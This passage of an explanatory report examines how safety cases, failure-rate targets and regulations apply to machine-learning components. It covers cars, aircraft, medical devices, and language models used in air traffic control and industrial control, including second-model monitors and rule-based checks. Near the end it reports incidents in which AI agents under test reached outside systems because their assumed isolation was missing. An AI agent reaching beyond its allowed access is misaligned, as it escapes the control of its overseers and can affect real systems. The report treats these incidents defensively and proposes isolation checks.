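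UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, centers on the safety case. It lists many topics that the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but sets no pass mark or minimum test mileage.

The new UN rules on automated driving take a similar approach and will have legal force in many countries. A UN forum adopted them in June 2026 as two regulations, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that there are two because countries that require a regulator's approval before a car goes on sale use a separate agreement from 1958.

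Manufacturers must show that an automated driving system drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the UN rules prescribe no fixed test procedures. The manufacturer submits a safety case of claims, arguments and evidence, and the authority reviews it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists further duties: audited safety management, credible test tools (including simulators), data recording and monitoring after release.

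The standard of a competent and careful driver is hard to quantify. Accident statistics include drunk and tired drivers, so a car that matches the average may still be worse than a careful person. If careful drivers have half the average death rate, Kalra and Paddock's test would require 550 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

Even the definition of a road user is unsettled. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) describes a May proposal to count animals as road users. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to return to the question in July. Officials are also drafting a document on how to interpret the rules and what evidence to provide. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*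 (2026), they expected to refine it for a September meeting.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. It can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which can't be right for this regulation. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected them to take effect in January 2027.

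The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles. An annex to the 2022 text gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and may include a chapter on safety cases. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that NHTSA will take comments until July 2027.

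### Aviation

Aviation has the clearest link between severity and tolerated failure rate. The binding US rule for large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1309, expresses it in words, and guidance supplies the numbers:

| Effect of the failure | How likely the rule lets it be | Usual figure, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous, such as death or serious injury to a few people aboard | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
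| Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, uses the same scale. A catastrophic failure also must not result from any single fault, however unlikely.

These figures apply to a failure of the aircraft's function, not to software faults. For ordinary software, regulators accept a development process that becomes stricter with the severity of the possible consequences. A learned component fits this arrangement badly because its measurable error rate may be far above the limit, and developing its code more carefully would not change that. Suppose a runway detector makes a dangerous error on 1 landing in 1,000, and the aircraft lands once per flight hour. To reach 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the rest of the system must let through no more than one in a million of those errors.

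In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first proposal on AI trustworthiness in aviation, and invited comments until February 2026. The proposal is not binding until EASA adopts it, and EASA's earlier concept papers on machine learning are only guidance.

SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have a joint committee working on a standard process for developing and certifying aircraft systems that contain machine learning. The standard, named ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, was still a draft in 2025. Such standards are voluntary, but once a regulator accepts one, following it is usually the easiest way to show compliance.

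### Medical devices

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most AI-enabled medical devices. The FDA's guidance on what to submit is not binding. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends describing the model, the data used to develop it, its performance in relevant patient groups, and how the company will monitor it in use. The draft sets no general minimum accuracy. An error rate that is tolerable in a model that sorts routine scans could be dangerous in one that chooses a drug.

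The FDA also has a procedure for planned changes, such as retraining. A 2022 law lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. In its final guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommends that the plan have three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The company developing the lung-tumour model from the previous section could use such a plan to add new slide scanners. It might commit to scanning 300 slides on both the old and new scanners, and to adding the new one only if no more than three slides get a different decision. If the FDA authorises the plan and the scanner passes, the company can add it without another submission. If five slides get a different decision, the plan doesn't cover the new scanner, and the company can't loosen the limit after seeing the result.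 SMIRK's change from 1% to 3% would have been much harder to make under a plan like this.

### Rules that apply across sectors

The EU AI Act is binding law. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk throughout the system's life and to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Neither article sets a threshold. Article 15 mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness but doesn't require every system to have one.

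These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in water and electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Articles 9 and 15 don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the Commission must take such requirements into account when it writes the rules for those sectors.

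The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, calls for organisations to show that a system's remaining risk is within a tolerance they set themselves and that the system can fail safely, particularly when it has to operate beyond the limits of its knowledge. The CISA guidance on industrial AI, also voluntary, advises operators to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control and leaves them to decide when.

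ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report on AI in safety functions and contains no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing safety standards. Class II doesn't fully fit those standards, but other methods can provide enough assurance. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might be in Class I, while a neural network that processes camera images is probably in Class II at best. The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements but was still a draft in 2025.

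### Who chooses the number?

| Document | Legal force in October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Hardware failures only |
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Voluntary | The developer's own |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | None, but a comparison with a careful driver |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Binding | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as an indication |
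| Aircraft safety rules | Binding | Up to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, in guidance |
| FDA device authorisation | Binding | Proposed by the company and reviewed by the FDA |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Binding, but not yet applicable | The provider's own |
| NIST framework, CISA guidance | Voluntary | The organisation's own |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information only | None |

Where a number exists, it applies to the vehicle, the aircraft or the hardware, and developers still have to work out what it means for the model. For the stop-sign car, the illustrative limit was one failure to slow in 50,000 miles, or one in 1,250 hours at 40 mph. If one in 8,000 of these failures killed somebody, failures at stop signs alone would account for the entire EU figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

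A manufacturer might instead assign 1% of that figure to stop signs and assume that one failure in 1,000 is fatal. The car could then fail to slow only once in 40 million miles, a limit 800 times stricter. With the same monitor and fallback, the detector could miss only about 1 sign in 2.2 million, and showing that with 95% confidence would take a test of about 6.5 million signs without a miss.

The manufacturer could also keep the original detector, which misses 1 sign in 2,700, and improve the monitor and fallback instead. They would then have to let through only about 1 detector error in 7,300, rather than 1 in 9. An assessor should ask first for the evidence behind the 1-in-7,300 figure, because almost all of the car's safety would depend on it.

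## Do these methods work for large language models and AI agents?

These methods work for some uses. A large language model is a learned component that generates text in reply to text. An AI agent is a system that uses such a model to choose and carry out actions, such as running a program or sending a command to a machine. If the model can act only through a few well-defined commands, engineers can put a simple check between it and the equipment, as they would for any other learned component. If the text itself has to be right, several assumptions from the earlier sections become much harder to justify.

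### Which assumptions weaken

The stop-sign car's ODD could be written down as limits on roads, weather and light, but a language model in a control room might receive any sentence an operator can type. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) notes that the examples used to train such models to behave safely cover only a sparse sample of an effectively unlimited range of interactions. Harm can also build up over a conversation in which every reply looks acceptable by itself, so tests of single replies can miss it. Even without such a build-up, a failure rate per reply can mislead in the same way as a failure rate per camera frame. If each reply has a 1 in 200 chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, 18% of 40-reply conversations will contain at least one unsafe reply.

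Outputs are also harder to score as right or wrong. A good answer can take many forms, and some wrong answers do much more harm than others. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, objects that existing measures of false medical advice treat all errors as equally severe. Experts don't always agree on how severe an error is. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, asked 40 air traffic controllers to rate the risk when a pilot repeats an instruction but drops a condition such as "after passing RIVER". Half rated it as high, 45% chose one of the two levels above that, and 5% rated it as low.

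Test results apply to one version of a model, but many users reach a language model over the internet, and the provider can change the model without changing its name. Chang and colleagues, who could record only the model names they had requested, warn that this may happen. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that engineers usually build in randomness, so the same input can produce different responses. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will probably pass a single test, but it has only a 35% chance of answering correctly ten times in a row. The assumption that a model will keep behaving as it did in testing is the easiest to restore, because a team can turn the randomness down and run a fixed copy of the model on its own computers.

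The simple checker is the hardest to restore. A short program can check whether a list is in order, but no comparably simple program can check whether a summary of a maintenance log omits the important fault. A checker that can read the log will probably be another language model. Ramnauth and colleagues give "do not escalate conflict" as an example of a rule that somebody would have to translate into criteria a system can evaluate as it runs.

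### The case for keeping them out of safety decisions

The industrial guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in systems that control physical processes. Its main reason is that these models can produce plausible but false information, which operators may act on. The guidance gives no error rates, so its advice is a judgement about the technology in general.

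The guidance describes smaller predictive models as typical near industrial equipment and language models as typical in the business offices, where they may work on data exported from the plant. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and warns that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Requiring a person to approve each action avoids that delay, but the person still has to notice when a fluent, confidently worded proposal is wrong.

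### What an air traffic control benchmark found

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, a paper for the language-processing conference EMNLP, reports error rates for models that interpret air traffic control messages, a safety-critical use. Controllers speak in short, regulated phrases, which should be easier to interpret than most language. In the first of two tasks, a model reads the transcript of a message and lists the actions in it, with details such as the aircraft's callsign, the altitude and the runway. Five controllers labelled 500 real messages from the United States and Europe with the correct answers.

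A standard score, F1, counts every detail equally. Chang and colleagues compare it with a score that weights details by consequence, using the 40 controllers' ratings. Callsign, altitude and runway have a weight of 1.0, heading 0.8, radio frequency 0.4 and the name of the control unit 0.2. If the model identifies the action, the score for that action is very nearly:

10^(−5s)

Here s is the missing details' share of the total weight. In the paper's worked example, a message tells an aircraft to turn to a heading and then contact the tower on a new frequency, and the details have a total weight of 2.4. Missing the frequency gives s = 0.4/2.4 and a score of 0.15, while missing the heading gives s = 0.8/2.4 and a score of 0.02. An ordinary weighted average would give 0.83 and 0.67, because the details the model got right would make up for the one it missed.

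These three outputs from the tests have similar standard scores but very different consequences:

| Message | What the model left out | Standard score | Consequence-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the approach and call the tower | The label for the tower (it kept the frequency) | 0.909 | 0.824 |
| Several instructions with an altimeter setting | The altimeter setting | 0.889 | 0.016 |
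| Climb and be level by a named point | Which aircraft should climb | 0.889 | 0.010 |

Even the best of the eight models, gpt-5.4, averaged only 0.737 on the standard score and 0.541 on the weighted score when given instructions but no examples. A news article, *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss* (Voss, 2026), claims that a model can score a perfect 1.0 and still misidentify a runway or altitude. That can't be true of the paper's standard score, because a 1.0 requires every labelled detail to match. The paper supports a weaker claim, that an answer can score about 0.9 and still lack something essential.

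The size of the gap between 0.737 and 0.541 doesn't mean much, because it depends on an arbitrary constant. The 5 in the formula comes from 10⁻⁵, which the researchers chose to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With 10⁻³, missing the frequency would score 0.32 rather than 0.15. Chang and colleagues report that varying the constant over four orders of magnitude left their scores unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

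Strict matching also exaggerates some failures. In 86 of 93 messages with a numerical heading, gpt-5.4 kept the number somewhere in the relevant part of its answer, but models often put the number in the wrong field, which counts as a miss. A person could still find the heading in the answer, but a program that reads only the heading field could not.

The share of messages with every action and every scored detail correct is easier to interpret. It was 44% for gpt-5.4 and highest, at 61%, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with added rules and worked examples. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 8% to 40%, or to 58% when the training gave more weight to critical details. Part of the difference between 40% and 58% may come from longer training, since the weighted version went through the data three times and the ordinary version twice. The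 researchers ran these tests in April and May 2026 and didn't include every leading model, so newer models may do better.

Accurate transcripts were also an assumption. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, used 1,000 ground-control messages from Singapore's Changi Airport. With clean transcripts, the best model got the action and all its critical details right in 42% of messages, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 16%. When the speech-recognition model Whisper transcribed the recordings, GPT-4o-mini's figure fell to almost zero. Testing the language model alone would not reveal this drop.

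Neither study shows how these errors would affect aircraft. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a test closer to the real job, in which human instructors assess AI agents on a regulator-certified simulator course for trainee controllers.

### Is a second language model a useful monitor?

Pilots repeat instructions so that controllers can catch misunderstandings. In the second task of *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, language models had to judge 1,000 such readbacks, of which 300 were correct and 700 contained errors that the researchers had inserted. The models also rated how dangerous each error was. The last column below converts the published rates, which are shares of all 1,000 readbacks, into shares of the 700 with errors:

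| Checker | Correctly judged right or wrong | Errors whose danger it underrated |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "wrong" every time | 70.0% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructions only | 79.4% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, instructions only | 77.4% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with rules and examples | 89.6% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions only | 70.6% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 94.4% | 11% |

With instructions only, the models did little better than a checker that rejects everything. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct danger rating for only 24% of readbacks and mostly erred by rating them too high, so its 4% is less good than it looks. Fine-tuning made it far more accurate overall but also made it underrate more errors.

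Even the fine-tuned models might raise too many false alarms in service. The test contains far more errors than normal traffic, and Chang and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is ready for deployment. If 1 in 100 readbacks in normal traffic is wrong, and a checker misjudges 5% of wrong readbacks and 5% of correct ones, only about one alarm in six will be real.

A second model may also be weakest where the first one fails. In the first task, missing conditions contributed to about half of the models' worst failures. In the second task, models given only instructions were poor at identifying readbacks that had dropped a condition, with F1 scores between 0.08 and 0.38 for the three models reported. If one model turns "climb after passing RIVER" into "climb", another may well accept it. The researchers didn't have one model check another's output, so the study doesn't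 show how often both would fail on the same message. But language models tend to share wrong answers, as an earlier section described, so a team would have to measure the overlap before relying on the second model.

Speed is another limit. The median time for one judgement, where the researchers recorded it, ranged from 1.2 to 8.2 seconds. A controller could perhaps wait that long, but the stop-sign car's monitor and switch had only 0.55 seconds.

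For conversations, there may be no simpler alternative. Ramnauth and colleagues use a second model, called an observer, to check a first model's proposed replies against written constraints, taking into account the conversation so far. The observer can block a reply, request a new one or redirect the conversation. They applied the design to small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. They don't claim a formal guarantee, since the observer can misread the situation and social norms are hard to turn into rules. Such an observer can add protection, but it can't serve as the verified monitor that runtime assurance requires.

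### Letting the model propose and a rule decide

An action is usually easier to check than a sentence. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which learned models propose actions, a rules engine compares each consequential action with fixed limits, and validated physics software makes the final decision. Language models turn people's requests into a structured format and help them review evidence. This design extends the Simplex pattern to a group of learned components.

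The earlier water tank, with room for 12 cubic metres and an inflow of 0.4 cubic metres a minute, shows how the rule could work. Suppose the model can only send a command to open the inlet for a stated number of minutes. The rule would block a 40-minute command, which would add 16 cubic metres, but allow a 25-minute one, which would add 10. This check doesn't require interpreting the operator's request, and it works the same way after the provider changes the model.

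The rule protects only against the hazard it describes. If the model keeps the inlet shut while the town runs out of water, the tank's level never exceeds the limit, so the plant needs a separate rule for low water. The high-water rule also has to read the level from a sensor, because one false number from the language model could otherwise make it fail.

Zheng and colleagues propose a similar division of work for cars, drones and robots. Language models would help engineers write specifications and help the system interpret its surroundings, but would not control it directly. If a component's output were too uncertain, it would have to report "unknown" instead of presenting a guess as fact. Independent checks would cover the models' outputs "wherever correctness can be formally specified". Correctness is easy to specify formally for a tank that must not overflow, but very hard to specify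 for a conversation with a distressed pupil. The paper sets out a research agenda, and its design still needs testing as a whole.

Grosvenor and colleagues do report tests. On aircraft shapes new to the system, the share of airflow simulations that converged (settled on an answer) rose from under 1% to 74% of 100 attempts. When they removed the rules layer, a measure of how well the simulation captured the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface fell by 13 percentage points. In a test on collision risk between objects in orbit, a specialised model combined with validated physics software scored higher than four other methods, including fully fine-tuned language models.

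These results are evidence that the design can do useful engineering work, but they don't measure how often the rules would let a dangerous action through. A converged simulation can also be wrong. The authors work for MSBAI, the company that built the system, so independent tests would be valuable. The most safety-critical application, a digital model for controlling a small nuclear reactor, is so far only an outline.

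### Whether the limits really hold

Restricting an agent to a few commands helps only if it has no other route to the equipment. The rule for the water tank is useless if the agent can also reach the valve through a forgotten maintenance connection. The same assumption matters during testing, when engineers let an agent make mistakes because they believe it can't affect anything outside the test. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a July 2026 disclosure by Anthropic describe agents under test that reached outside systems because the isolation that testers had assumed was missing.

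Isolation therefore belongs in the assumption register, with its own evidence and its own response:

| Assumption | Test before the agent runs | Check while it runs | Action if violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach only the commands and systems on its list | People outside the project look for other routes | A separate system records and limits all connections | Cut the agent's connections and return the plant to conventional control |

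The system that cuts the connections has to work without the agent's cooperation. The team should also repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new tool, even if the model is unchanged, because each tool can open a route that the earlier test didn't cover.
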